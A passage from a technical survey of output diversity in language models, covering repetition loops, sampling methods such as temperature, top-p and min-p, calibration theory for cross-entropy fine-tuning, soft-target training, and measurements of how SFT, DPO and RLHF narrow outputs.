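Peakedness alone doesn't account for loops. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, trained translation models on source sentences cut to between 0% and 100% of their length. The less of the source a model received, the more texts could count as correct, and both its entropy and its repetition under beam search increased. Given a tenth of one source sentence, a model produced "A child, a child, a child" and so on. But in 1,000 random samples per sentence, repetition matched that of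 the human translations at every setting, so the loops were concentrated in the most probable outputs. Riley and Chiang also flattened the distributions with label smoothing, which hardly changed the amount of repetition.

Fine-tuning on good data later made loops rarer in chat models, but loops came back in reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, generating 20 answers per problem at each temperature. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on the answers of the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its greedy answers, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B.

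Pipis and colleagues trace one cause of looping to how maximum likelihood training handles a step that the small model cannot learn. Suppose the larger model makes progress with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3, and progress requires the right one of five steps that the small model cannot tell apart. The likelihood is highest when the small model splits the 0.7 evenly, giving each step 0.14. The restatement keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most likely choice because the probability of progress is spread so thinly, so greedy decoding picks it again and again. Higher temperatures removed most of the looping, but the small models' answers stayed longer than the large model's, and they call temperature a stopgap.

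### Why a higher temperature is a poor cure

Raising the temperature moves probability from the peak to everything else, and most of everything else is the tail. Suppose one token has 0.95 and 50,000 tail tokens share the other 0.05 equally, at one in a million each. At temperature τ, the tail's total becomes:

tail share = 50,000 × (10⁻⁶)^(1/τ) / [0.95^(1/τ) + 50,000 × (10⁻⁶)^(1/τ)]

At τ = 1.3 the numerator is 1.21 and the top token's term is 0.96, so the tail receives 56% of the probability. It receives 16% at τ = 1.1 and 84% at τ = 1.5. Equal shares are the worst case, because an uneven tail with the same total would gain less.

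Raising the temperature adds little probability to a plausible alternative. If the top token has 94%, one good alternative has 1%, and the tail is the same as before, a temperature of 1.3 raises the alternative to 1.3% and the tail from 5% to 55%.

Top-p sampling limits the damage only if it is applied before the temperature change, but then it can also remove the variety. With a threshold of 0.9, top-p keeps only the top token of the original distribution. If the temperature change comes first, the top token has only 44% of the probability, and top-p includes about 41,000 tail tokens to reach 90%.

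Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the top token's. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed the method and recommends a fraction of 0.05 to 0.1. In the example with one good alternative, a fraction of 0.05 at τ = 1.3 gives a threshold of 2.2%, which removes the whole tail but also removes the alternative, at 1.3%. At a temperature of about 1.52 or higher, the alternative passes the threshold and receives about 5%, while the tail is still removed. Min-p can thus recover a rare option if that option is clearly more probable than the tokens in the tail.

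Nguyen and colleagues illustrate min-p with a sentence about rainbows whose next word should be *light*. A temperature of 3 cut the probability of *light* from 98.3% to 34.4%. Top-p raised it only to 38.2%, while min-p raised it to 80.9% and left *sunlight* as the only other option.

On grade-school mathematics problems with Mistral 7B, min-p's score fell from 30.9% at a temperature of 1 to 18.4% at 1.5, while top-p's fell from 27.7% to 0.7%. Min-p scored only 6.2% at a temperature of 2, so it delays the collapse but doesn't prevent it. The results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are weaker evidence. At a temperature of 3, min-p scored 24.6% while the other methods fell below 6%, but random guessing among the four options would score 25%. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) disputes the claimed advantages of min-p more broadly.

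Truncation has a theoretical justification. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a non-zero probability in the true distribution. The proof does not guarantee that every good token is kept.

Truncation and temperature cannot selectively restore an alternative that training has pushed down among unsuitable tokens. Truncation sets some probabilities to zero and multiplies the rest by a common factor, so the ratios between the surviving tokens do not change. Temperature changes the ratios but not the ranking. Suppose fine-tuning leaves *coffee* at 0.95 and lowers *tea* to one in a million, the same probability as thousands of unsuitable tokens. Any cut-off that keeps *tea* then keeps those tokens too. Distinguishing *tea* from them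 requires further training or a separate signal about which tokens are suitable.

### Valid alternatives among the invalid ones

Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined how often this happens in 14 open models. They define validity as the total probability of acceptable answers. They define diversity as the exponential of the entropy among those answers, divided by their number, so it is 1 when all are equally likely. A distribution is order-calibrated if every valid next token is at least as probable as every invalid one. It is shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of valid answers that begin with it.

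Under the second standard, every valid answer is equally desirable. A model that minimized cross-entropy by perfectly matching the uneven frequencies in human answers would therefore fail it.

To test the order, they took open-ended prompts from *NoveltyBench*, forced the model to continue with each candidate token in turn, and completed each answer with greedy decoding. A second model, Qwen3.5-35B, graded the answers, and a token counted as valid if its answer scored at least 9 out of 10 on grammar, meaning and overall quality. The grader agreed with human labels on 81% of 100 answers, so individual labels are noisy. Their main test used every tenth token among the top 1,000 at three successive positions, giving up to a million branches.

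In one story that began with "In", the top-ranked next token was *2045*, which led to a valid story. *Darth*, at rank 35,007, and *cartoons*, at rank 42,273, also led to valid stories, but the token at rank 208 produced the non-word "Ineeded". Across the prompts, even a cut-off chosen separately for each position had to exclude valid tokens or include invalid ones, and this trade-off worsened from the first position to the third. Larger models did only slightly better. The researchers leave open whether pretraining or a later stage causes this mixing of valid and invalid tokens, but training on one-hot targets would contribute to it by narrowing the gap between the best alternatives and the tail.

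The losses multiply along an answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call a position hard if any cut-off that loses little precision there must lose a fixed share of the valid answers. They measure both losses as minus the logarithm of what remains. If m positions are hard, with a precision loss of at most η forcing a recall loss of at least ρ, a cut-off that gives valid answers with probability at least 1 − δ can reach at most this share of them:

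exp(−ρ × (m + log(1 − δ)/η))

The formula applies when the bracketed term is positive. If 20 hard positions each lose a fifth of the valid answers (ρ = 0.22), with η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, less than 2% of the valid answers stay reachable.

To estimate how much diversity is lost in practice, they built an oracle filter that uses information no deployed system has. It sampled the first two tokens of each answer only from those already labelled valid, then let generation continue normally. They compared it with each standard method at the most diverse setting that kept validity at 0.8 or above.

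| Method | Embedding distance (higher is more varied) | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| No cut-off | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The gap between the oracle and top-k is small compared with the spread around each figure, which is 0.11 to 0.21. The oracle also sampled uniformly from the valid tokens at the first position, so part of its gain may come from a flatter distribution rather than better selection.

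A second set of tests isolated the shape of the distribution by asking for a random series of digits. A model should give every series the same probability, and the researchers could compute the probability it actually gave each one. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct concentrated its probability on a few series. Raising the temperature spread the probability over more series but increased the share of invalid outputs faster, and this trade-off was worse for four digits than for two.

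Adjusting temperature can fail to produce answers that are both valid and diverse, even when the model ranks every valid token above every invalid one. Suppose two tokens are valid, and each token in the ranking has q times the probability of the one before. The invalid tokens then share q² of the probability. Limiting their share to 1% requires q = 0.1, which splits the two valid tokens 91 to 9. After 20 such positions, 82% of answers are valid, but the effective number of valid answers is only 0.04% of the million available. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that, for distributions that decay in this way, diversity at a fixed level of validity shrinks exponentially with the number of positions that offer a choice.

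Their last comparison used a cut-off rule that was given the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to name a random US state, this rule reached full validity and full diversity at a suitable temperature. The states all ranked above the invalid tokens, so top-k, top-p and min-p fell short only because they did not cut at the boundary between the two. When the sum of a random series of digits had to meet a condition, the rule also fell short, because some valid digits ranked below invalid ones.

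## Overfitting, and how much data a calibrated spread needs

If training has mixed good alternatives in with unsuitable tokens, no decoding rule can reliably separate them, so the variety of a model's output depends on how closely its probabilities match the true spread of the data. Skobelev et al. and Li et al. agree that cross-entropy matches this spread better when data are plentiful, but they disagree about whether the remedy is more data or a different loss.

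### Loss, confidence and correctness

A model overfits when further training keeps lowering its loss on the training examples but raises its loss on held-out examples, which come from the same source but are not used in training. The held-out loss can rise even if the model makes no more mistakes. Suppose a model answers two-option held-out questions and is right 70% of the time. If it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.7, its average loss is 0.61. With the same accuracy, the loss is 0.76 at a probability of 0.9 and 1.39 at 0.99.

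Researchers usually call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that modern classifiers had become worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a model trained with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as cross-entropy, can still be poorly calibrated because it doesn't suit the data or because it overfits.

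Guo and colleagues favoured temperature scaling, which applies a single temperature chosen on held-out data. It can correct overall confidence but is less useful for restoring variety, as an example from Skobelev and colleagues shows. The target gives six outcomes the probabilities 0.30, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.30, or 4 effective choices. The model gives them 0.50, 0.25, 0.12, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, or about 3. A temperature of about 1.49 raises the model to 4 as well, but the sixth outcome then has a probability of 0.04, compared with the target's 0.30.

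Skobelev and colleagues call a model calibrated when two of its answers to a prompt agree as often as two answers from the target population do. They use the term to describe variety rather than confidence.

Language models overfit quickly in fine-tuning. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models with about 8 billion parameters on four customer tasks, with 5,000 examples per task and separate runs of one, two, four and eight epochs. In every case the held-out loss reached its minimum by about two epochs and then rose. After eight epochs it was 40% to 120% higher on the harder tasks. A model with 1.7 billion parameters overfitted more.

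Answer quality, as measured by a judge built for each task, did not fall with it, but held steady or rose through eight epochs. This may be because the held-out loss depends on the probability of one particular reference answer. A model that concentrates on its own preferred wording gives less probability to the reference, even if both answers are equally good. But O'Neill and colleagues had also refined the training answers until they passed the same judge, so the scores partly reflect how closely the models fit the training data. Performance did fall on a separate test of general instruction-following. One model fully fine-tuned on the customer-support task scored 0.73 on this test after two epochs and 0.34 after eight, while the untuned models at that size scored about 0.78.

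*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests 12 confidence scores on six models fine-tuned on translation, question answering and mathematics, for 216 combinations of score, model and task. Some scores came from token probabilities and others from the agreement between repeated answers. To test a score, the researchers discarded answers from the least confident upwards and measured the quality of the rest. A result of 1 means the score ranked the answers perfectly by quality, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

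After fine-tuning, this ranking was worse in 112 combinations (43 of them statistically significant) and better in 104 (47 significant). The result could drop by up to 0.29 from one epoch to the next. Fine-tuning therefore changes how useful a confidence score is, but not in a predictable direction. Part of the change occurs because a pretrained model often does not attempt the task at all. Between the first and last epochs of fine-tuning, 110 combinations got worse, but only two significantly.

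This test cannot detect overconfidence by itself, since raising every answer's confidence by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged. As more direct evidence, the same paper reports that the average token log-probability rose from one epoch to the next for more than half of the test answers in all 18 pairings of model and task. For Llama 3.1-8B on question answering, it rose for 53% of answers, but only 8% rose in both confidence and quality. Some of the others may already have been good. On some tasks, answers that resembled the training data also received slightly higher confidence.

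### What a small sample does to a distribution

A small sample alone can narrow a distribution. Suppose a model is just a table of how often each token followed each context in the training data. Its probabilities equal the observed frequencies, so it minimises cross-entropy on that data exactly.

Suppose the context occurred n times, and let c be the true collision probability. Sampling from the table means picking one of the n observations at random. Two samples pick the same observation with probability 1/n, and then they must agree. Otherwise they pick two different observations, which agree with probability c. The table's expected collision probability is therefore

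1/n + (1 − 1/n) × c = c + (1 − c)/n

If people choose one word 60% of the time in a given context and another 40%, c is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52.

| Observations of the context | 60/40 choice | 100 equally likely options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.011 |
| True value | 0.52 | 0.01 |

With one observation, the table always outputs the observed word. Averaged over many datasets, the tables would still match the true frequencies, since 60% would hold the common word and 40% the rarer one. But a developer trains on only one dataset, so that dataset's chance features affect every answer the model gives.

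Dividing by c gives the expected collision ratio, 1 + (N − 1)/n, where N = 1/c is the true effective number of choices. The ratio is at most 1.1 once n reaches 10 × (N − 1). That takes about ten observations for the 60/40 choice and 990 for 100 equally likely options, so open-ended positions need far more data than nearly settled ones. The excess also compounds over successive choices. Skobelev and colleagues give the example of an answer with 50 successive choices, each among 100 equally likely options and each with 1,000 independent observations. The ratio is 1.099 at each choice and 1.099⁵⁰, or about 112, for the whole answer.

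In this formula, n counts independent observations, so training ten times on the same example does not raise it. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar pattern in real fine-tuning. For the same total number of training passes, 10,000 fresh examples gave a lower held-out loss than repeated passes over 5,000 in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. But even with 10,000 or 15,000 examples, training for four epochs was worse than the better of one and two epochs.

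Skobelev and colleagues warn that no adjusted value of n makes the formula hold for a transformer in general, because a neural network shares its weights between contexts. They use a different calculation for neural networks.

### Variance, bias and alignment

Imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data and from a new random start. At a given context, let p be the true distribution and let b be the bias, the average fitted distribution minus p. Skobelev and colleagues show that the expected collision ratio R is

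E[R] = 1 + (variance + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b) / c(p)

The variance term is the sum, over all tokens, of the variance in the fitted probability between runs. The squared bias, ‖b‖², is the sum of the squared errors in the average fitted probabilities. Neither can be negative, so both push towards collapse. The alignment term, 2 p·b, is twice the sum of each token's bias times its true probability. It is positive when the average fitted probabilities are too high for common tokens, and negative when they are too high for rare ones.

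The 60/40 choice shows how the terms combine. Its true collision probability is 0.52.

| Fitted model | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Expected collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a single observation | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always gives 80/20 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Always gives 50/50 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| Gives 60/40 in half of the runs and 40/60 in the other half | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.52 |

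The last row has exactly the right collision probability, although half of its runs assign the highest probability to the wrong word. A model can therefore have a collision ratio of 1 without having learned the right distribution.

Skobelev and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning has no built-in bias towards collapse, but their formula gives this only limited support. Under the formula, a fitted model can be too varied only if the alignment term is negative and large enough to outweigh the other two. If the fit is unbiased, any variation between runs produces collapse. The formula also holds for any method of fitting, so it explains how limited data can narrow a distribution but doesn't show that cross-entropy narrows it less than another loss would.

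### A bound on the gap

Their main theorem limits how far a model's collision probability can be from the target's:

|c(p) − c(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

Here q is the model's distribution, and KL(p‖q) is the forward KL divergence, the part of the expected cross-entropy that training can reduce. The bound also holds if a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching.

The proof uses the fact that a collision probability is the average, over pairs of independent draws, of a quantity between 0 and 1. The gap between the two collision probabilities is therefore at most the total variation distance between the two distributions over pairs, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, bounds that distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between the pair distributions. The KL divergence for a pair of independent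 draws is twice that for a single draw, so the gap is at most the square root of the single-draw KL divergence.

For example, if people split 60/40 and the model gives 80/20, the KL divergence is 0.105. The bound allows a gap of 0.32, and the actual gap is 0.16. The gap must go to zero as the KL divergence does. Cross-entropy training therefore leads to the right amount of variety if it reaches the lowest possible expected loss, but the theorem does not specify how much data that takes.

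### Three experiments

In their synthetic experiment, Skobelev and colleagues generated text from two artificial languages whose probabilities they knew exactly. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 dataset sizes, which let them estimate all three terms.

In one language the models started from random weights, which spread their probability widely, giving a collision ratio of 0.24 before training. The alignment term was negative at every dataset size, and at the smallest size, 32,000 sequences, it left the models too varied. At most larger sizes the variance and squared bias outweighed it, and the models were too narrow.

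In the other language, the models had learned to favour 32 common tokens before fine-tuning, and their collision ratio started at 5.24. After fine-tuning on 500 sequences it was still 4.53, mainly because the fitted models differed so much between runs. The alignment term was positive only between about 2,300 and 21,500 sequences, and it never accounted for more than 31% of the excess. The starting distribution affected the result but did not determine its direction.

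The survey experiment used answers from the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, which cover the United States, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. Each prompt described a person by age, sex, education and similar traits, then asked a survey question and for the letter of one option. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the listed letters with the answers of real people from the same demographic group. They estimated the human collision probability by counting how often two different respondents gave the same answer, which removes the 1/n effect because no respondent is paired with themselves.

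Three of the four models began with output distributions that were too narrow on all three surveys, with median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began with a ratio close to 1. The medians on the General Social Survey were as follows:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest at any dataset size | With all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2-2b-it | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
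| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |

Fine-tuning on a small dataset cut Qwen3.5-2B's effective number of choices by more than half, although the model was almost perfectly calibrated beforehand. Li and colleagues attribute this kind of narrowing to cross-entropy training on limited data. With more than about 3,000 examples, the narrowing disappeared, and all 12 combinations of model and survey had medians within 10% of 1.

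With all the data, the median total variation distance between the model's answers and the human ones also fell, from 0.32–0.76 to 0.06–0.11. The median collision ratios were 1.03 to 1.08 against respondents whose answers were not used in training or in checking the loss. Errors on individual questions could still be large, since these figures are medians.

The third experiment used CodeNet, a collection of programs that people submitted to programming contests. To score the similarity of two programs, Skobelev and colleagues turned each into a syntax tree and counted the edits needed to change one tree into the other. For example, two accepted solutions whose 34-node trees differ by two edits have a similarity of 0.97. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem before and after fine-tuning.

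Fine-tuning on human solutions broadened the outputs of the two Gemma models and narrowed those of the two Qwen models, which had started too varied. On the same problems before and after training, the Gemma models' median ratios both fell to 0.97, from 1.04 and 1.64, while the Qwen models' rose from 0.74 and 0.84 to 0.92 and 1.00.

The results for code are less reliable than those for surveys. The comparison excludes programs that Python cannot parse, and the share that parsed rose from 13.5% to 89.7% for one Qwen model. The researchers also left some generation settings at each model's defaults, so the Qwen and Gemma figures are not strictly comparable.

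### From surveys to instructions

Three thousand examples is surprisingly few. It amounts to about eight answers for each of the 376 questions in the General Social Survey, and at most about one example for every six combinations of question and demographic group on which the researchers tested the models. Estimating the spread of answers separately for each combination would fail almost completely with so little data, so the fine-tuned models must have applied what they learned about one group or question to others.

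This is easier with surveys than with instruction-following because each answer is a single letter from a short list, so there are few effective choices to learn and errors don't compound over a long text. The same questions also appear in training and testing, and only the respondents differ. CodeNet is closer to ordinary instruction data because its answers are long, but it has nearly 1.8 million accepted Python submissions, an average of hundreds per problem.

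Most instruction datasets have one response per prompt, so the model must learn the range of good answers from the responses to similar prompts. Sixty thousand varied instructions may include only a few that resemble any particular one. None of the three experiments tests this case with real text.

The theorem offers little reassurance here, because its guarantee weakens as the number of good answers grows. In terms of the effective number of choices N, it gives

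N_model ≥ N_target / (1 + N_target × √KL)

If the target has 1,000 effective answers and the KL divergence is 0.01, the guarantee is 1,000 / (1 + 1,000 × 0.1), or about 10. Guaranteeing even 500 would require a KL divergence of one millionth. The divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response, so an average excess of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over 100 tokens, and at that point the bound allows any gap. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no useful number for their CodeNet results. A model could still do much better than the guarantee, but that has to be measured.

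Matching the spread of the training data produces varied outputs only if the data are varied. A model that perfectly imitates the responses of a single teacher model has a collision ratio of 1 relative to that teacher, even if the teacher always gives the same advice. Training on more data from the same teacher would make the model reproduce this narrowness more exactly. Skobelev and colleagues' remedy therefore needs a large sample from a varied source, and they say that covering the target distribution remains difficult when data are limited.

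### Soft targets

Another approach is to give the model more information at each position with a soft target, which assigns probability to several tokens instead of one. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes standard fine-tuning as cross-entropy against a one-hot target and treats the choice of target as a design decision. If a soft target equals the true distribution, training pulls the model towards the right spread even when the context occurs only once.

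Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested this with prompts that asked for one random number from a specified distribution, such as a Gaussian with a given mean and spread. They listed the possible answers with their probabilities and calculated the correct next-token distribution after every partial answer. For example, if the answers 10, 12 and 25 have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and each digit is a token, the first token should be 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a 1, the next should be 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. Soft-target training minimises the KL divergence from these distributions to the model's.

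They compared it with ordinary cross-entropy on sampled answers, which they call hard-target training. Over the course of training, each prompt came with 32 fresh draws from its distribution. Across 12 models, both methods typically cut the sampling error by a factor of two to four, including on types of distribution that were absent from training. The hard-target runs used about ten times as many updates, but with equal numbers of updates the two methods' results were statistically indistinguishable. Plain cross-entropy can therefore teach a model the right spread if that spread is present in the data. This supports Skobelev and colleagues' view, though in a setting where fresh samples were very easy to generate.

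The training also affected ordinary language. Baldelli and colleagues asked the models for random items such as cities, names and foods, 100 times per prompt, and calculated the share of distinct answers. They also measured utility on *NoveltyBench*, which gives credit for good answers that differ from earlier ones.

| Model | Different answers: before / soft / hard | Utility: before / soft / hard |
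|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 11% / 49% / 36% | 3.39 / 4.10 / 3.85 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 6% / 40% / 30% | 2.27 / 2.86 / 2.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-it | 36% / 19% / 18% | 3.39 / 3.13 / 3.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 36% / 73% / 77% | 3.79 / 2.18 / 2.62 |

Utility rose for 8 of the 12 models under both methods. GPT-OSS-20B gave more varied but less useful answers, and the two Llama models became more repetitive. Scores on grade-school mathematics fell substantially, perhaps because the models were trained to give short answers without reasoning. Variety learned from random numbers therefore carries over only partly to other tasks, and the training sometimes makes answers less useful or less accurate.

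For ordinary instructions, nobody knows the true distribution of good answers. *SoFT* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the relative probabilities of the alternative tokens from the base model. Its target is the distribution closest to the base model's, in KL divergence, that gives the demonstrated token at least a minimum probability τ. If the base model already meets the minimum, the target is the base model's distribution. Otherwise, the demonstrated token gets probability τ and the probabilities of all the other tokens shrink by the same factor.

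For example, suppose the base model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the demonstration contains the third, and τ is 0.6. Multiplying the other three probabilities by (1 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5 gives a target of 0.2, 0.15, 0.6 and 0.05. This target has 2.35 effective choices and keeps the other three tokens in their original order.

Jing and colleagues choose τ separately for each response, so that the initial push towards the demonstrated tokens is a set fraction of the push from ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 36,000 solutions from several teacher models and tested it on eight benchmarks, counting a task as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. The geometric mean of the scores was 62.9 for the base model, 59.5 after ordinary fine-tuning and 65.9 with soft targets. On separate tasks involving tools and multi-step interaction, Qwen3-8B scored 30.1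 as the base model, 31.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 36.9 with soft targets.

These scores measure variety only indirectly. The method also preserves the base model's spread, whether or not that spread is right. Before any fine-tuning, three of the four models in the survey experiment already gave a much narrower spread of answers than people did, and a target built from the models' own probabilities would have preserved much of that narrowness.

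## Output diversity measured before and after fine-tuning

Instruction data rarely include the full range of good answers, so researchers usually judge the effect of fine-tuning on a real model by comparing it with its base model. This comparison shows how much variety each stage of training removes or adds, which Skobelev and colleagues' comparison with human data does not.

### Early measurements

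In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained models under controlled conditions and measured diversity after each step of a typical training pipeline. They separated token-level diversity, which is how widely a model spreads its next-token probabilities, from output diversity, which is how much its complete answers differ. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently, so one cannot be used as a measure of the other. Most of the models were small and from the Pythia family, so it was unclear whether the results held for larger models.

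Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied the stage that follows supervised fine-tuning. They used versions of Meta's LLaMA 7B that had learned with cross-entropy either to summarise Reddit posts or to follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trained these models further. In RLHF, a reward model learns to score answers from human choices between pairs of them, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps it near its starting point:

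reward = score − 0.05 × KL(new model‖supervised model)

If training reached the exact optimum of this objective, each answer's probability would be its probability under the supervised model multiplied by exp(score/0.05) and rescaled. Two answers that the supervised model found equally likely would then have odds of about 7 to 1 if their scores differed by 0.1, and about 22,000 to 1 if they differed by 0.5. Real training may not get that far, but the objective itself pushes probability towards a narrow set of high-scoring answers, however much data there is. Cross-entropy does not do this when data are plentiful.

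Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at a temperature of 1. They measured the number of distinct phrases, the embedding distance between answers, and how often sentences from different answers contradicted or implied each other. The RLHF models gave substantially less varied answers to the same prompt than the supervised models did. When the researchers pooled one answer from each prompt, the RLHF models' pool was also less varied on some measures, so these models had become somewhat more uniform even across different subjects. But RLHF also improved performance, including on kinds of input that were absent from training.

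Their reference is the supervised model, not the base model. Any variety that cross-entropy fine-tuning had already removed does not appear in their figures.

### Six models before and after cross-entropy fine-tuning

Klypa and Cherednichenko measured that missing step while testing their replacement loss, TOFU. They fine-tuned six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo-2-13B, Mistral-12B and Pythia-12B had only been pretrained. They suspected that the developers had already done some further training on the other three, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B.

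Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned each model for one pass over Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 machine-generated instructions and responses. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which stores the model's weights in 4-bit precision and trains only small added matrices. They then sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, with nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a limit of 64 tokens.

They used two sets of prompts. Short Stories has 100 four-sentence stories for the model to finish, and Small Prompts has 129 short questions. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored the answers from 0 to 5 for coherence, consistency and fluency. To check that the results did not depend on Alpaca, they repeated the experiment with 57,400 highly rated responses from another dataset, UltraFeedback. The results on Small Prompts were as follows, with Self-BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100:

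| Model | Self-BLEU: base / Alpaca / UltraFeedback | Quality: base / Alpaca / UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-12B | 12.7 / 44.5 / 45.1 | 3.8 / 4.2 / 3.8 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 13.9 / 45.0 / 43.9 | 3.8 / 4.3 / 3.8 |
| Pythia-12B | 8.4 / 35.9 / 32.0 | 2.6 / 3.8 / 3.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.2 / 44.5 / 42.8 | 3.5 / 4.2 / 3.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 31.5 / 44.9 / 44.3 | 3.8 / 4.1 / 3.7 |
| Phi-4-14B | 17.6 / 46.6 / 48.0 | 3.9 / 4.2 / 3.8 |

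Overlap between answers rose in all six models and more than tripled in four of them. Quality also rose with Alpaca, but with UltraFeedback the quality scores of four models stayed the same or fell slightly, while overlap rose about as much. This suggests that overlap did not rise simply because the models stopped giving bad answers.

The six base models had Self-BLEU scores from 8.4 to 31.5, but after fine-tuning on either dataset, five of the six scored between 42.8 and 48.0. Diversity after fine-tuning therefore depended little on the model's initial diversity. Either narrow data or the loss itself could explain this, so the result does not settle the dispute over the cause.

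On Short Stories, Alpaca training roughly doubled Self-BLEU for five models, from 9.3–13.8 to 22.5–24.8. The exception was Qwen-3-8B, whose score fell from 24.9 to 22.3 while its quality rose from 2.9 to 4.6. Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute this to the model's earlier training. Before Alpaca training, Qwen-3-8B kept trying to reason step by step instead of finishing the story, even without an instruction template. Its answers therefore already overlapped, and fine-tuning replaced them with answers that were about as uniform. They conclude that studies of supervised fine-tuning should use models with no earlier post-training.

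In one example of such repetition, they asked the Alpaca-trained Mistral-12B for a funny joke ten times. It told a joke about a chicken at a séance four times and one about scientists who don't trust atoms three times. O'Mahony and colleagues mention a similar complaint that ChatGPT seemed to tell only a handful of jokes.

The 4-bit precision does not explain the result. When Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at normal precision, its Self-BLEU on Small Prompts was 52.7, higher than the 44.5 in the table. Prompt format is a more serious concern, because the fine-tuned models received an instruction template and the base models did not. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that chat templates, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, reduce diversity on their own. Part of the gap may therefore come from the template.

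Self-BLEU also measures only wording. Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the fine-tuned models on *NoveltyBench*, which measures differences in meaning, but did not report the base models' scores on it.

### Three training routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues examined diversity in meaning as well as wording, and tracked how it changed at each stage of training. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model and three groups of models, 12 in all, that its developers had trained from it.

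The Think models learned to write out their reasoning before answering. They first trained on 2.3 million supervised examples from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The last stage was reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

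The Instruct models went through the same three stages but learned to answer directly. Their supervised stage started from the fine-tuned Think model, not the base model. It used about 2.2 million examples without reasoning traces, drawn from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

The six RL-Zero models were trained with reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without supervised fine-tuning or DPO, using rewards for mathematics, code, instruction-following or a general mixture.

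Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, covering summaries, code, mathematics, instructions, stories and contested questions. They used a temperature of 0.6 with nucleus sampling at 0.95, and removed the Think models' reasoning so that only final answers counted. They applied four measures: distinct phrases, embedding distance, logical contradiction between answers, and the Vendi Score. This table gives the average embedding distance as a share of the base model's:

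| Route | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | 93% |

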